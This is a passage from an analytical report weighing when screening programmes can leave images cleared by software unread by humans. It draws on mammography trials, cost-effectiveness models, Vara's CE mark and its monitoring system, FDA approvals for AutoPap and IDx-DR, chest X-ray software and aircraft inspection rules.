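PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, kept both radiologists. Each could choose, exam by exam, whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" then showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Showing the area only after the radiologist's first judgment reduces the risk of automation bias.

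An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software. In these exams, radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which viewer to use. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This put more cancers in the control group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to exams that could plausibly have been read in either viewer.

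| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. Several other methods gave similar results, as did a check on whether the adjustment created an effect where none existed. A randomised trial like MASAI is still better evidence.

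The extra cancers found in PRAIM also look less valuable to detect than those found in MASAI. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was in situ cancer. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM followed some women for only 200 days, which is too short to count interval cancers.

### What people found among the clears

PRAIM's most useful data on whether to drop review come from the 262,055 exams that the software tagged as normal. Two radiologists still read each one. The radiologists found 45 cancers, or one in about 5,800 exams, and recalled 3,022 women who turned out not to have cancer, about 67 for each cancer found.

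Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these exams. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, but reading time by about 43%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

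The 45 cancers amount to an error rate of 0.017% among the cases the software cleared. The true rate is higher, because this figure leaves out cancers that the software and both readers missed. Those cancers matter for judging the software, but not for deciding whether to keep the two readers, who didn't catch them.

The radiologists may also have caught fewer cancers because they trusted the tag:

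| Exams tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Exams per cancer found | 7,745 | 4,287 |

A difference this large in the cancers found would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Automation bias could explain it, but radiologists who trusted the tag too much should also have recalled fewer women. The AI group recalled slightly more. The difference could also have come from how radiologists chose their viewer.

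AITIC came closer to testing what happens when nobody reads the exams that software clears. All 31,301 women's exams went through both ordinary double reading and a parallel procedure in which Transpara cleared the low-risk exams by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Double reading could therefore reveal cancers that the software had wrongly cleared. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the Transpara procedure cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* adds that recalls rose by about 14%.

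The extra detection came from ordinary digital mammography, where the software-led procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, Elías-Cabot's team found no real change in detection or recalls. As in MASAI, the total combines two effects. Radiologists found more cancers in the exams they read with the software's help, which could outweigh cancers missed in the exams they didn't read.

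### What a missed cancer would have to cost

In a Barcelona study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) give the simplest estimate of when a second human reader pays. They took 28,636 mammograms that two radiologists had read and worked out the results if the first had decided alone. The two readers found 148 cancers, and the first alone would have found 137. The second reader added €132,311 in staff costs and about €51,200 in other costs, nearly all for further tests.

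Dividing the total of €183,523 by the 11 extra cancers gives €16,684. A second reader in Barcelona therefore paid if missing a cancer cost more than about €17,000 at 2010 prices. Counting the distress of women recalled needlessly would raise that figure.

Double reading is worth paying for if finding each extra cancer is worth €16,684. Posso and colleagues conclude that it doesn't appear cost-effective, because that figure is twice the average cost of finding a cancer with one reader. But this comparison doesn't show whether the extra cancers are worth the money, since the last few are nearly always more expensive to find than the average one.

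*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* provides enough information to estimate roughly what a missed cancer costs. In its main scenario, software sorts the exams and about 30% get a second human reader. Over the lifetimes of 1,000 women, this finds about 17 cancers at screening that would otherwise be found later, saves €59,872 in treatment and gains 10.8 quality-adjusted life years. After allowing for the model's 3% annual discount on future costs and benefits, finding a cancer at screening gains about 1.15 quality-adjusted life years and saves about €6,400 in treatment. At €50,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a missed cancer costs about €64,000, so Barcelona's second reader was easily worth paying for.

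In the Swedish model, a reading costs €2.70, a consensus discussion €5.40 and a recall €371. At those prices, having two people read the 262,055 exams that PRAIM's software cleared, and following up the findings, would cost about €2.6 million. That is €58,000 for each of the 45 cancers, just below the €64,000 that a missed cancer costs. The cost per cancer is about €42,000 using only the control group's results and about €79,000 using only the AI group's. At Swedish prices, a programme would therefore neither gain nor lose much money by dropping these readings.

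British prices could change that answer. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) and *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) both modelled the NHS programme, but the second study's price per reading is more than four times the first's.

| Model | One human reading | Software, per exam | Result |
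|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish model | €2.70 | €1.90 | Sorting saves €59 per woman over her lifetime |
| Vargas-Palacios and colleagues | £5.90 | £4.72 | Replacing one of two readers roughly breaks even |
| Hill and Roadevin | £25.11 | £5.91 | Replacing both readers saves £160 per woman over her lifetime |

In the Swedish model, the software's licence costs €20,840 per 1,000 women, slightly more than the €20,703 it saves in human reading. The net saving comes entirely from cheaper treatment, which depends on the software finding more cancers early. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues assumed that the software was slightly less sensitive than two readers but produced slightly fewer false positives. On those assumptions, it was worth buying at up to £5.50 per exam. Raising its specificity to 99% lifted that limit to £8.85, while raising its sensitivity by about five percentage points made little difference.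 When the software was assumed to be worse than the readers on both measures, it wasn't worth using even for free.

Hill and Roadevin found that software alone was the best value, using accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD. Their results also show what each human reader would add once the software is in use. For every 100,000 women invited:

| Change | Extra lifetime cost | Extra cancers found at screening | Cost per extra cancer |
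|---|---|---|---|
| From software alone to software and one person | £12.8 million | 142 | About £90,000 |
| From software and one person to software and two people | £10.4 million | 20 | About £520,000 |

These costs already include treatment, so the last column shows what the health gain alone would need to be worth. The first human reader adds far more than the second. But the £520,000 is very uncertain, because it is based on a difference of only 20 cancers between two simulations that each found more than 4,800.

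Two of the model's figures make human readers look like poor value. Hill and Roadevin put a radiologist's average salary at £113,962. At 1,600 working hours a year, £25.11 pays for about 20 minutes of a radiologist's time, but PRAIM's radiologists averaged about a minute or less per exam. Overheads and expensive temporary staff can explain only part of that gap. If all the extra cost were scaled down in proportion to Vargas-Palacios and colleagues' price of £5.90, the first human reader would cost about £21,000 per extra cancer detected.

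Earlier detection also has very little value in the model. Replacing one of the two human readers with software finds 219 more cancers at screening and prevents 39 deaths, but gains only 19 quality-adjusted life years. In the Swedish model, the health gain per extra cancer found is more than seven times as large. Before using either model to decide how many people should read a mammogram, a programme should measure what its own readings cost and find out why the two estimates of health gain differ so much.

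### Vara's certificate to clear exams alone

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that its software had received a CE mark for reporting clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The mark allows the software to be sold in Europe for organised screening, but not for women who have symptoms. According to MedTech Dive, at least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining screening mammograms. A programme that now uses two readers could therefore use none for clearly normal mammograms and one for the rest, which is a bigger change than the one tested in AITIC.

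The share that goes unread depends on the threshold at each site. Vara says a system called ATMON sets this threshold and then monitors the mammography equipment, the software's daily performance, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate for changes. If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits for this reversion rule.

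Some such monitoring is necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on live exams at 12 NHS sites, without affecting care. The live exams differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold. ATMON could catch a problem like that quickly, because a change in equipment or in the software's scores shows up at once.

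A rise in missed cancers among the exams the software clears is much harder to detect. The typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months and found about 250 cancers, only about 4 of them in exams the software had cleared. If nobody read the cleared exams and the software began missing ten times as many of these cancers, the site would find about 35 fewer in 20 months. Chance alone often changes the total by 16, so the detection rate would give a weak and very late warning. Auditing a sample of the unread exams would be more direct, though expensive when errors are so rare, and Vara didn't mention an audit in its announcement.

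The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) points out that PRAIM, the study Vara presents as its main evidence, didn't test AI clearing mammograms alone. Two radiologists read every exam, and the study wasn't randomised. Vara also funded the study, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the paper. Vara's figure of 461,818 women is the number the researchers analysed after exclusions, though The Next Web wrongly says it doesn't appear in the paper.

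Vara argues that the accuracy of the algorithms was no longer the main obstacle. In its view, a model that does well in a trial can still perform worse on new equipment or with a different group of women, so continuous monitoring matters more than a single result. The company says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. It expects programmes to adopt the new mode gradually, and hopes the certificate will make it easier to run prospective studies.

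PRAIM supports Vara's case better than the criticism suggests, because it shows what two radiologists found in a quarter of a million exams that the software had cleared. But Vara updated the underlying models three times during the study, so the 45 cancers don't measure the error rate of any single version. The longer follow-up will show how many women with cleared exams developed interval cancers, which would be more informative than the headline rise in detection. Vara could also publish the records it has collected since 2019, with the number of cancers later found among cleared exams at each site and for each version.

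### What the law and screening programmes allow

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require a person to read every image, and the form of oversight can vary with the risk and the system's autonomy.

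Vara presents ATMON as a way to meet this duty, and it does help people monitor and stop the software. But if the software wrongly clears an exam that nobody looks at, nobody can override it, so regulators will have to decide whether supervising a site as a whole is enough. The duty doesn't yet apply to this kind of product. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

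A CE mark lets a company sell the software but doesn't oblige any programme to use it. The binding German guideline that Eisemann and colleagues describe requires two radiologists to read every exam, so it would have to change before exams cleared by the software could go unread there. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that double reading is also standard in Norway. Swedish hospitals have already moved some exams to a single reader. Since 2021, Linköping University Hospital has assigned a second reader only to exams that Transpara scores 8 to 10.

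England still has two people read each mammogram, but it is testing alternatives. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch in November of EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The researchers will randomise whole clinic days, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. They will compare double reading with two uses of software, as the second reader and as a sorter, and calculate what each approach costs the NHS. According to the participant information sheet (EDITH, 2026), the software will help NHS experts in both AI groups. The trial should therefore provide better evidence on dropping the second reader than on dropping both readers.

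In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so software that replaced a reader would often leave none. The Food and Drug Administration's regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which the agency last amended in 2023, require each report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. Under those rules, software can mark suspicious areas or put urgent exams first, but a physician must read every exam, including the ones the software clears.

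## Other medical images that may be reported without a reader

Since 1998, the FDA has allowed machines to report some medical images other than mammograms without a human reader. It allowed this first for cervical smears and then, in 2018, for photographs of the retina. In Europe, chest X-rays followed in 2022, four years before Vara's certificate for mammograms. The conditions attached to these permissions differ from those a break-even calculation would suggest.

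### Cervical slides

A cervical (Pap) smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells that could become cancer, but can miss some of them. According to *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, 613 Polish smears that laboratories read as negative from 2010 to 2013 were followed by a diagnosis of invasive cancer, or 2.1 in every 10,000 negative results.

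US federal rules therefore require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the smears that cytotechnologists have read as negative. The recheck has to include some slides chosen at random and some from women at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish it before reporting those results.

The first machine used was NeoPath's AutoPap. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates its original approval to September 1995, for rechecking slides that people had already passed. NeoPath then asked for the machine to screen slides before people did. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, and that the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

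The FDA agreed that May. Its approval statement, which BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, contains these conditions:

- AutoPap may release up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully, with no further review.
- It must pick at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review.
- Laboratories may not use it on slides they designate as high risk.
- Trained staff must operate it under a qualified supervisor.

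Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 eligible slides. Ordinary practice takes about 10,950 readings, including the 10% recheck. With AutoPap, people read 7,500 slides and reread 1,500 of them. If the second review replaces the ordinary recheck, readings fall by about 18%, although people no longer read 25% of the slides.

The second review leaves out the released slides, so it can't measure the machine's misses. The 10% rule doesn't seem to measure them either, since it covers cases that a person has interpreted.

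Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes the supporting trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than current practice. But as in AITIC, better reading of the other slides could have made up for misses among the released ones.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial, tested AutoPap's successor, the BD FocalPoint, on slides from women in Greater Manchester and analysed the released slides separately. People also read every slide in full, and doctors examined the women whose results called for it. The table counts lesions serious enough to treat, including cancers.

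| Slides the machine would have released | Slides | Serious lesions | Share of releases that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 3,740 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Other, such as follow-up smears | 829 | 8 | 0.97% |
| All | 4,569 | 10 | 0.22% |

The machine released 22% of slides, and these held 3.1% of the serious lesions found. The count leaves out lesions that both the machine and the people missed, as with the exams that PRAIM's software tagged as normal. The error rate was about 18 times as high on non-routine slides as on routine ones, which supports the FDA's decision to keep high-risk slides away from the machine.

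A quick human check would have added little. Laboratory staff rechecked each released slide for 90 seconds and caught none of the four most serious lesions. They flagged 26 slides, none of which led to a diagnosis that needed treatment. A full reading did find the lesions, but Kitchener and colleagues calculated that reading every slide by hand would be better value only if finding one additional serious lesion was worth £2,500.

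They present this as a case for releasing slides unread, but manual screening already cost £2,838 per serious lesion found, so £2,500 to find another looks like a fair price. The case for release is stronger for routine slides alone, because people would have to read about 1,870 released slides to find one lesion, instead of about 460, and the cost would be nearer £10,000. That estimate is based on only two lesions.

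The rest of the automated system did worse. For slides it didn't release, the machine showed the screener a few selected areas, and the screener read the whole slide only if something there looked abnormal. With this help, from FocalPoint or a rival system, screeners found 8% fewer serious lesions than with ordinary reading. Experts reviewed 61 of the missed lesions and found that the machine had displayed the abnormal cells in 46. Kitchener and colleagues therefore recommended against automated reading overall, although they judged the release option very reliable.

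Some cervical screening programmes have since switched to testing first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In the Netherlands, according to *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, laboratories examine cells only from women who test positive, and people still do most of that reading. The British professional body IBMS also sees a role for digital cytology only after a positive HPV test.

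This removes most of the slides that a machine could safely have released. Prevalence is higher among the remaining slides, so a larger share of the machine's releases would be wrong. Newer software has a smaller role. According to the FDA's review, the algorithm in Hologic's Genius system assists a person reviewing digital images of the slide.

### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Yearly examinations can prevent most of the resulting blindness, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that specialists are scarce, doctors don't always refer patients, and patients don't always go.

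In April 2018 the FDA authorised a program called IDx-DR for use in primary care. A member of staff photographs each eye twice. The program then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a referral, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months (American College of Physicians, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018). According to the announcement, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation (Healio, *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection*, 2018). AutoPap had been allowed to release negative slides for 20 years by then, but people still read every slide it didn't release.

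Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, where the camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Experts at a reading centre graded separate, more detailed images. The targets, set in advance, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For the 819 people with complete results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
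|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* gives 87.2% and 90.7% after correcting for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled diabetes. Specificity clearly beat its target. Whether sensitivity did is less certain, because its 95% range starts at 81.9%. Sensitivity would have been 80.7% if all 35 people without a completed expert grading had had the disease.

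The program was wrong in 25 of its 581 clears (4.3%). That is almost 70 times the error rate of the 90%-sensitivity machine in the running example, where reviewing every clear was worthwhile. The FDA nevertheless called the risk of false negatives low, reasoning that retinopathy progresses slowly, repeat screening gives more chances to find it, and some patients will see an eye specialist anyway. The program also flagged everyone whose retinopathy was clearly beyond the cut-off, though it missed 3 of 19 people with swelling at the centre of the retina.

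Repeating the screen next year protects patients less than it might seem to, because the same person tends to get the same result. In a test described in the FDA's file, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. Two screens in a row are therefore likely to miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if each had an independent 12.6% chance of missing the disease. The second screen will catch a missed case mainly because the disease has got worse, which may happen only after it is too late for treatment.

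A false call in diabetic eye screening does little harm because the patient only gets a referral. People with diabetes should already see an eye specialist every year, so the FDA saw no significant added risk. By contrast, a woman with a false call on a mammogram may need a biopsy.

Each referral still takes up an appointment. If 5% of patients had more than mild retinopathy, the program would flag about 143 in every 1,000, and 70% of those flags would be false. This would reduce the workload of a clinic that would otherwise have had to see all 1,000, but it may add to an already long queue at a clinic that had been seeing only a few of them.

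Human review of the clears could pay for itself. If a grader charged $10 to check one patient's photographs, checking all 581 clears would cost $5,810, or $232 for each of the 25 misses if the grader caught them all. A year's delay in finding the disease could easily cost more than that. The better argument for leaving out the reader is that the alternative for many patients is no examination. Even an eye clinic that never missed a case would find more disease than the program only if more than 87% of these patients attended.

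### Retinal systems in use

FDA's *TPLC* database lists three makers with cleared systems of this kind: Eyenuk, AEYE Health and Digital Diagnostics, which now sells IDx-DR as LumineticsCore. It shows one adverse event report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. According to a warning on its label, IDx-DR doesn't check for glaucoma. The single report isn't evidence that missed cases of retinopathy are rare, because a clinic will seldom learn that a patient who tested negative had the disease.

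Medicare has paid a national rate for these readings since 2022, about $45 in the first year. Its usual method adds up staff and equipment time, which left out most of the cost of the software, so officials used the rate for another eye-care service. At that rate, screening the 819 people in the IDx-DR trial would have cost about $213 for each case found. If the prevalence had been 5% instead of 24%, each case found would have cost about $1,030.

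*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer takes on liability by contract, and the paper calls this arrangement exceptional. The clinics presumably find it attractive, because their staff cannot judge whether a result is right.

Results outside the original trials vary:

- *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a study of Eyenuk's EyeArt that covered more than 100,000 primary care visits. Sensitivity was 91.3% and specificity 91.1%.
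- *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* found that software in Danish clinics identified healthy patients well but made many false calls.
- *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested a program called DAIRET, which found only 59.5% of people with any retinopathy.

The DAIRET figure isn't comparable with the other products' figures because it includes mild disease, which IDx-DR is supposed to clear. Patients with mild disease stay in the yearly programme, and treatment at that stage is mainly better control of blood sugar and blood pressure. A clinic that wants to find mild disease early should not rely on a clear result from either program.

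### Chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. In the rollout Oxipit described, a hospital first runs the software on old X-rays to see how many it could report, then has radiologists check its new reports, and only then lets it report without their review.

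Two studies of the AI tool reached very different results on the films it cleared. Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) tested it on films from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on films from four Danish hospitals.

| | Oulu | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Share with findings | 52% | 72% |
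| Films cleared | 1,701 | 130 |
| Share of all films cleared | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong clears | 9 | 10 |
| Share of clears that were wrong | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Sensitivity | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Both sensitivities are above 99%, but wrongly cleared films were more than 14 times as common in Denmark. The hospital patients were sicker, and the software recognised fewer of the normal films, so its few misses made up a larger share of the small group it cleared. The studies also defined findings differently. In Oulu, the nine misses were slightly enlarged hearts, faint shadows in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. In Denmark, only one of the ten wrongly cleared films had a critical finding.

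In their reports, the radiologists in the Danish study missed 28% of the abnormal films and 6.5% of the critical ones. A reader who checked the films the machine cleared might therefore also have missed several of the ten.

The main objection to dropping the reader is how little time it saves. At one minute per film, Changi General Hospital would need roughly 2,400 hours a year to read its films. Clearing films without a reader would save about 205 of those hours at the Danish rate and about 430 at the Finnish rate. The true saving would probably be smaller, because normal films are the quickest to read.

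Even with Oxipit's CE mark, a hospital may not be allowed to leave a film unread. The EU's radiation protection directive makes a practitioner responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the result. National authorities have to decide whether a report from software meets that requirement.

British regulations require hospitals to record a clinical evaluation of every radiation exposure and to give the tasks involved to trained people, which seems to leave little room for reporting an image that nobody has looked at. In 2023 the health assessment body NICE called for more research before the NHS adopted chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer, even with a clinician reviewing the images.

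The FDA has cleared programs that mark possible findings on chest X-rays or move urgent films up the queue, but as of mid-2025 it had cleared none to report a film without a human reader. The approach it took with IDx-DR is harder to apply to chest X-rays, because a normal chest report has to rule out dozens of diseases, often in someone who is already ill, while IDx-DR has to rule out only one, in patients without symptoms.

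### What the permissions have in common

| | Cervical slides | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the studies above | 1.5% | 24% | 52% and 72% |
| Share cleared | 22% | 71% | 18% and 9% |
| Share of clears that were wrong | 0.22% | 4.3% | 0.5% and 7.7% |
| Usual result of a miss | A treatable lesion keeps growing | Treatment starts later | Anything from no harm to an untreated cancer |
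| Next chance to find it | The next screen, three or five years later in England at the time | The next yearly screen | Only if someone takes another image |
| Who is liable | Probably the laboratory | The manufacturer, by contract, for IDx-DR | Not settled by the CE mark |

The strictest limit on unread results applies to the images that are wrongly cleared least often. AutoPap may release at most a quarter of slides without a reader, while a retinal program may clear any number of patients. Error rates alone can't explain this difference, but the time until the next screen might. A woman whose slide AutoPap wrongly released could wait years for another smear, while a patient with diabetes should be screened again in 12 months.

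Little of this appears in the FDA's conditions. The AutoPap conditions cover the share of slides released, the second review, the excluded slides and the supervision. The IDx-DR conditions cover the type of patient, the camera and staff training. They also require patients to be retested or referred when the photographs are too poor to use, and the maker to have a protocol for deciding which software changes could affect safety. The FDA's rules for later retinal programs require evidence of accuracy but set no minimum.

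The FDA discussed the consequences of a false call and the chance of catching a missed case later when it weighed IDx-DR's benefits and risks. Its conditions only partly address later detection. They require a warning that follow-up care is critical, but nobody has to make sure that the patient comes back. Neither set of conditions includes a maximum prevalence, a value for the harm of a miss, or a rule about liability, so anyone using these cases as precedents has to infer them.

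Neither set requires an audit sample of the clears or a reversion rule. An audit would take little work in retinal programs. At a prevalence of 5%, about 0.7% of IDx-DR's clears would be wrong, so an expert who checked 1,000 of them could find about seven misses. In routine cervical screening, at the rate in the Manchester trial, 1,000 checks would usually find one miss or none.

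## Aircraft maintenance inspection

Aircraft inspectors check that mechanics have worked correctly, for example that a flight control moves in the right direction, and search for damage such as cracks, dents and lightning burns. The rules that require a second person mostly apply to checks of mechanics' work, while most of the new software is for finding damage.

### Checking another person's work

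In the United States, each airline's manual must list the maintenance jobs that someone must inspect afterwards. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, which gives the federal rules in force in August 2026, calls these *required inspections*. The list must include every job that could endanger the aircraft if a mechanic did it badly or fitted the wrong part. The person who did the work may not inspect it. Inspectors need training and specific authorisation, and they work under an inspection unit separate from the mechanics. If an inspector rejects a job, only the unit's supervisors or the manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance can overrule them.

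European rules leave more choice. The regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) requires an "error-capturing method" after any critical maintenance task. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1536* (2015) defines a critical task as one in which a mistake could directly endanger the flight. *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an independent inspection by a second qualified person as one possible method. Mechanics may reinspect their own work only in unforeseen circumstances when nobody else is available. An organisation that failed to assign a second person to the shift can't use this exception.

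European and US regulators also try to stop one person from making the same mistake twice. Under EASA's guidance, nobody should have to fit the same component to several safety-related systems during one check. US rules for twin-engine aircraft that fly far from an airport restrict work on two similar systems during one visit. An airline that can't avoid such work must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person supervise directly. Software that reads the images from both engines could also repeat an error, but these clauses cover only technicians.

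These rules depend on how bad a mistake could be, not on how often mechanics make one, so none of them relaxes as measured error rates fall. The US rules contain some numerical limits, but these can only lead to more scrutiny. For example, an airline flying twin-engine planes up to two hours from an airport must review its operations if engines shut down in flight more than 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours. A lower rate doesn't exempt it from any required inspections.

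Whether a rule requiring inspection of every job that could endanger an aircraft is too strict depends on how often a mistake in the job causes an accident. Suppose an inspection costs $50, inspectors catch 80% of mistakes, and every mistake they miss causes a $50 million accident. Inspection then pays unless mechanics make fewer than one mistake in 800,000 jobs. Showing that they meet that rate would take about 2.4 million jobs without an error, so an exemption would be of little use. But if only one mistake in 1,000 causes an accident, the break-even rate is one in 800, and about 2,400 error-free jobs would be enough. The rule probably covers some jobs of this second kind.

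### What the signature covers

After maintenance, a person has to release the aircraft to service. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an authorised, certificated mechanic or repairman to sign for the release. In Europe, authorised certifying staff issue the release certificate after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered.

The American signature certifies that no *known* condition makes the aircraft unairworthy, and the European certificate similarly refers to known problems. Neither guarantees that the aircraft has no cracks. If software misses a crack in an image and nobody looks at the image, the crack remains unknown and either statement is still true.

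In the United States, the person who signs for an inspection also certifies that the work followed the airline's manual. If the manual requires people to look at every photograph, the signer certifies that they did. If the manufacturer and regulator accept a procedure in which software discards half of the photographs, the same person could sign even though nobody had looked at the discarded ones. The inspection procedure is therefore a better guide than the signature to how much human review remains.

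### Damage tolerance

When inspectors search for cracks, safety depends heavily on repeated inspections. *Damage tolerance* means assuming that a part may already have a crack and inspecting it often enough to find the crack before the part fails. In outline, engineers take four steps:

1. They calculate how fast a crack grows under normal loads and how long it can become before the part breaks.
2. They test an inspection method to establish the smallest crack it can reliably find.
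3. They count the flights it takes for a crack to grow from that size to the breaking size.
4. They divide that number by the number of chances they want, which gives the longest safe interval between inspections.

The usual standard for step 2 is *90/95*, which means a POD of at least 90%, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Engineers test the method on cracks of many sizes, fit a POD curve, and draw its lower 95% confidence limit. The 90/95 crack size is where that limit reaches 90%. Finding 29 out of 29 cracks, as in the qualification test described earlier, meets the standard for a single size. Testing more cracks usually brings the lower limit closer to the curve, so the 90/95 size can shrink even if the method hasn't improved.

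Suppose a method has a 90/95 size of 0.10 inch, a part breaks when its crack reaches 1.60 inches, and the crack doubles in length every 3,000 flights. The crack takes four doublings, or 12,000 flights, to grow from 0.10 to 1.60 inches, so inspecting every 4,000 flights gives three chances to find it. The crack is at least 0.25 inch long at the second inspection and at least 0.63 inch at the third, so it should be easier to find each time.

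A method that reliably found cracks of 0.05 inch would add one more doubling in crack size, or 3,000 flights. The airline could then inspect every 5,000 flights and still have three chances to find the crack. Halving the detectable size would extend the interval by only a quarter, because most of the time gained depends on how fast a small crack grows.

The 90/95 size gives little information about how often a method misses much larger cracks. Suppose one method finds 90% of cracks of every length, while another finds 90% of 0.10-inch cracks and practically all half-inch ones. Both have the same true 90% point, but the first is far more dangerous because it misses 10% of half-inch cracks. Lindgren (2023), in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, stresses that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, not the smallest it can find.

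Large errors are a particular concern with machine learning. Lindgren, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes training a neural network on synthetic data sets of 50 to 14,000 points. With small training sets, the network sometimes made unusually large errors, even on noise-free data. In an inspection, such an error could mean missing a large crack. Large sets of real cracks are hard to collect because engineers modify or replace a part once they start finding many cracks in it.

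### Three chances, or the same chance three times

If three inspections each have a 90% chance of finding a crack and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same software misses the same crack each time, the miss rate approaches one in 10.

The next table covers cases between these extremes. In every case, the method misses 10% of cracks on average. It will miss some of these cracks at every inspection, and it misses the others only by chance.

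| Share of cracks missed every time | Cracks that escape all three inspections | Chance that a crack missed at the first inspection also escapes the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 11 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 5% | 50 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 in 1,000 | 100% |

If the method can never detect 1% of cracks, about eleven times as many are missed as the simple multiplication predicts. A fourth inspection would cut the figure in the top row to one in 10,000 but would hardly change the others.

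The figures in the last column also affect the cost of a miss. If a crack that escapes all three inspections causes a $50 million accident, a miss at the first inspection costs an average of $500,000 when errors are independent, but about $25 million when the method cannot detect 5% of cracks. The break-even error rate for human review is one-fiftieth as high in the second case, even though the POD at each inspection is still 90%.

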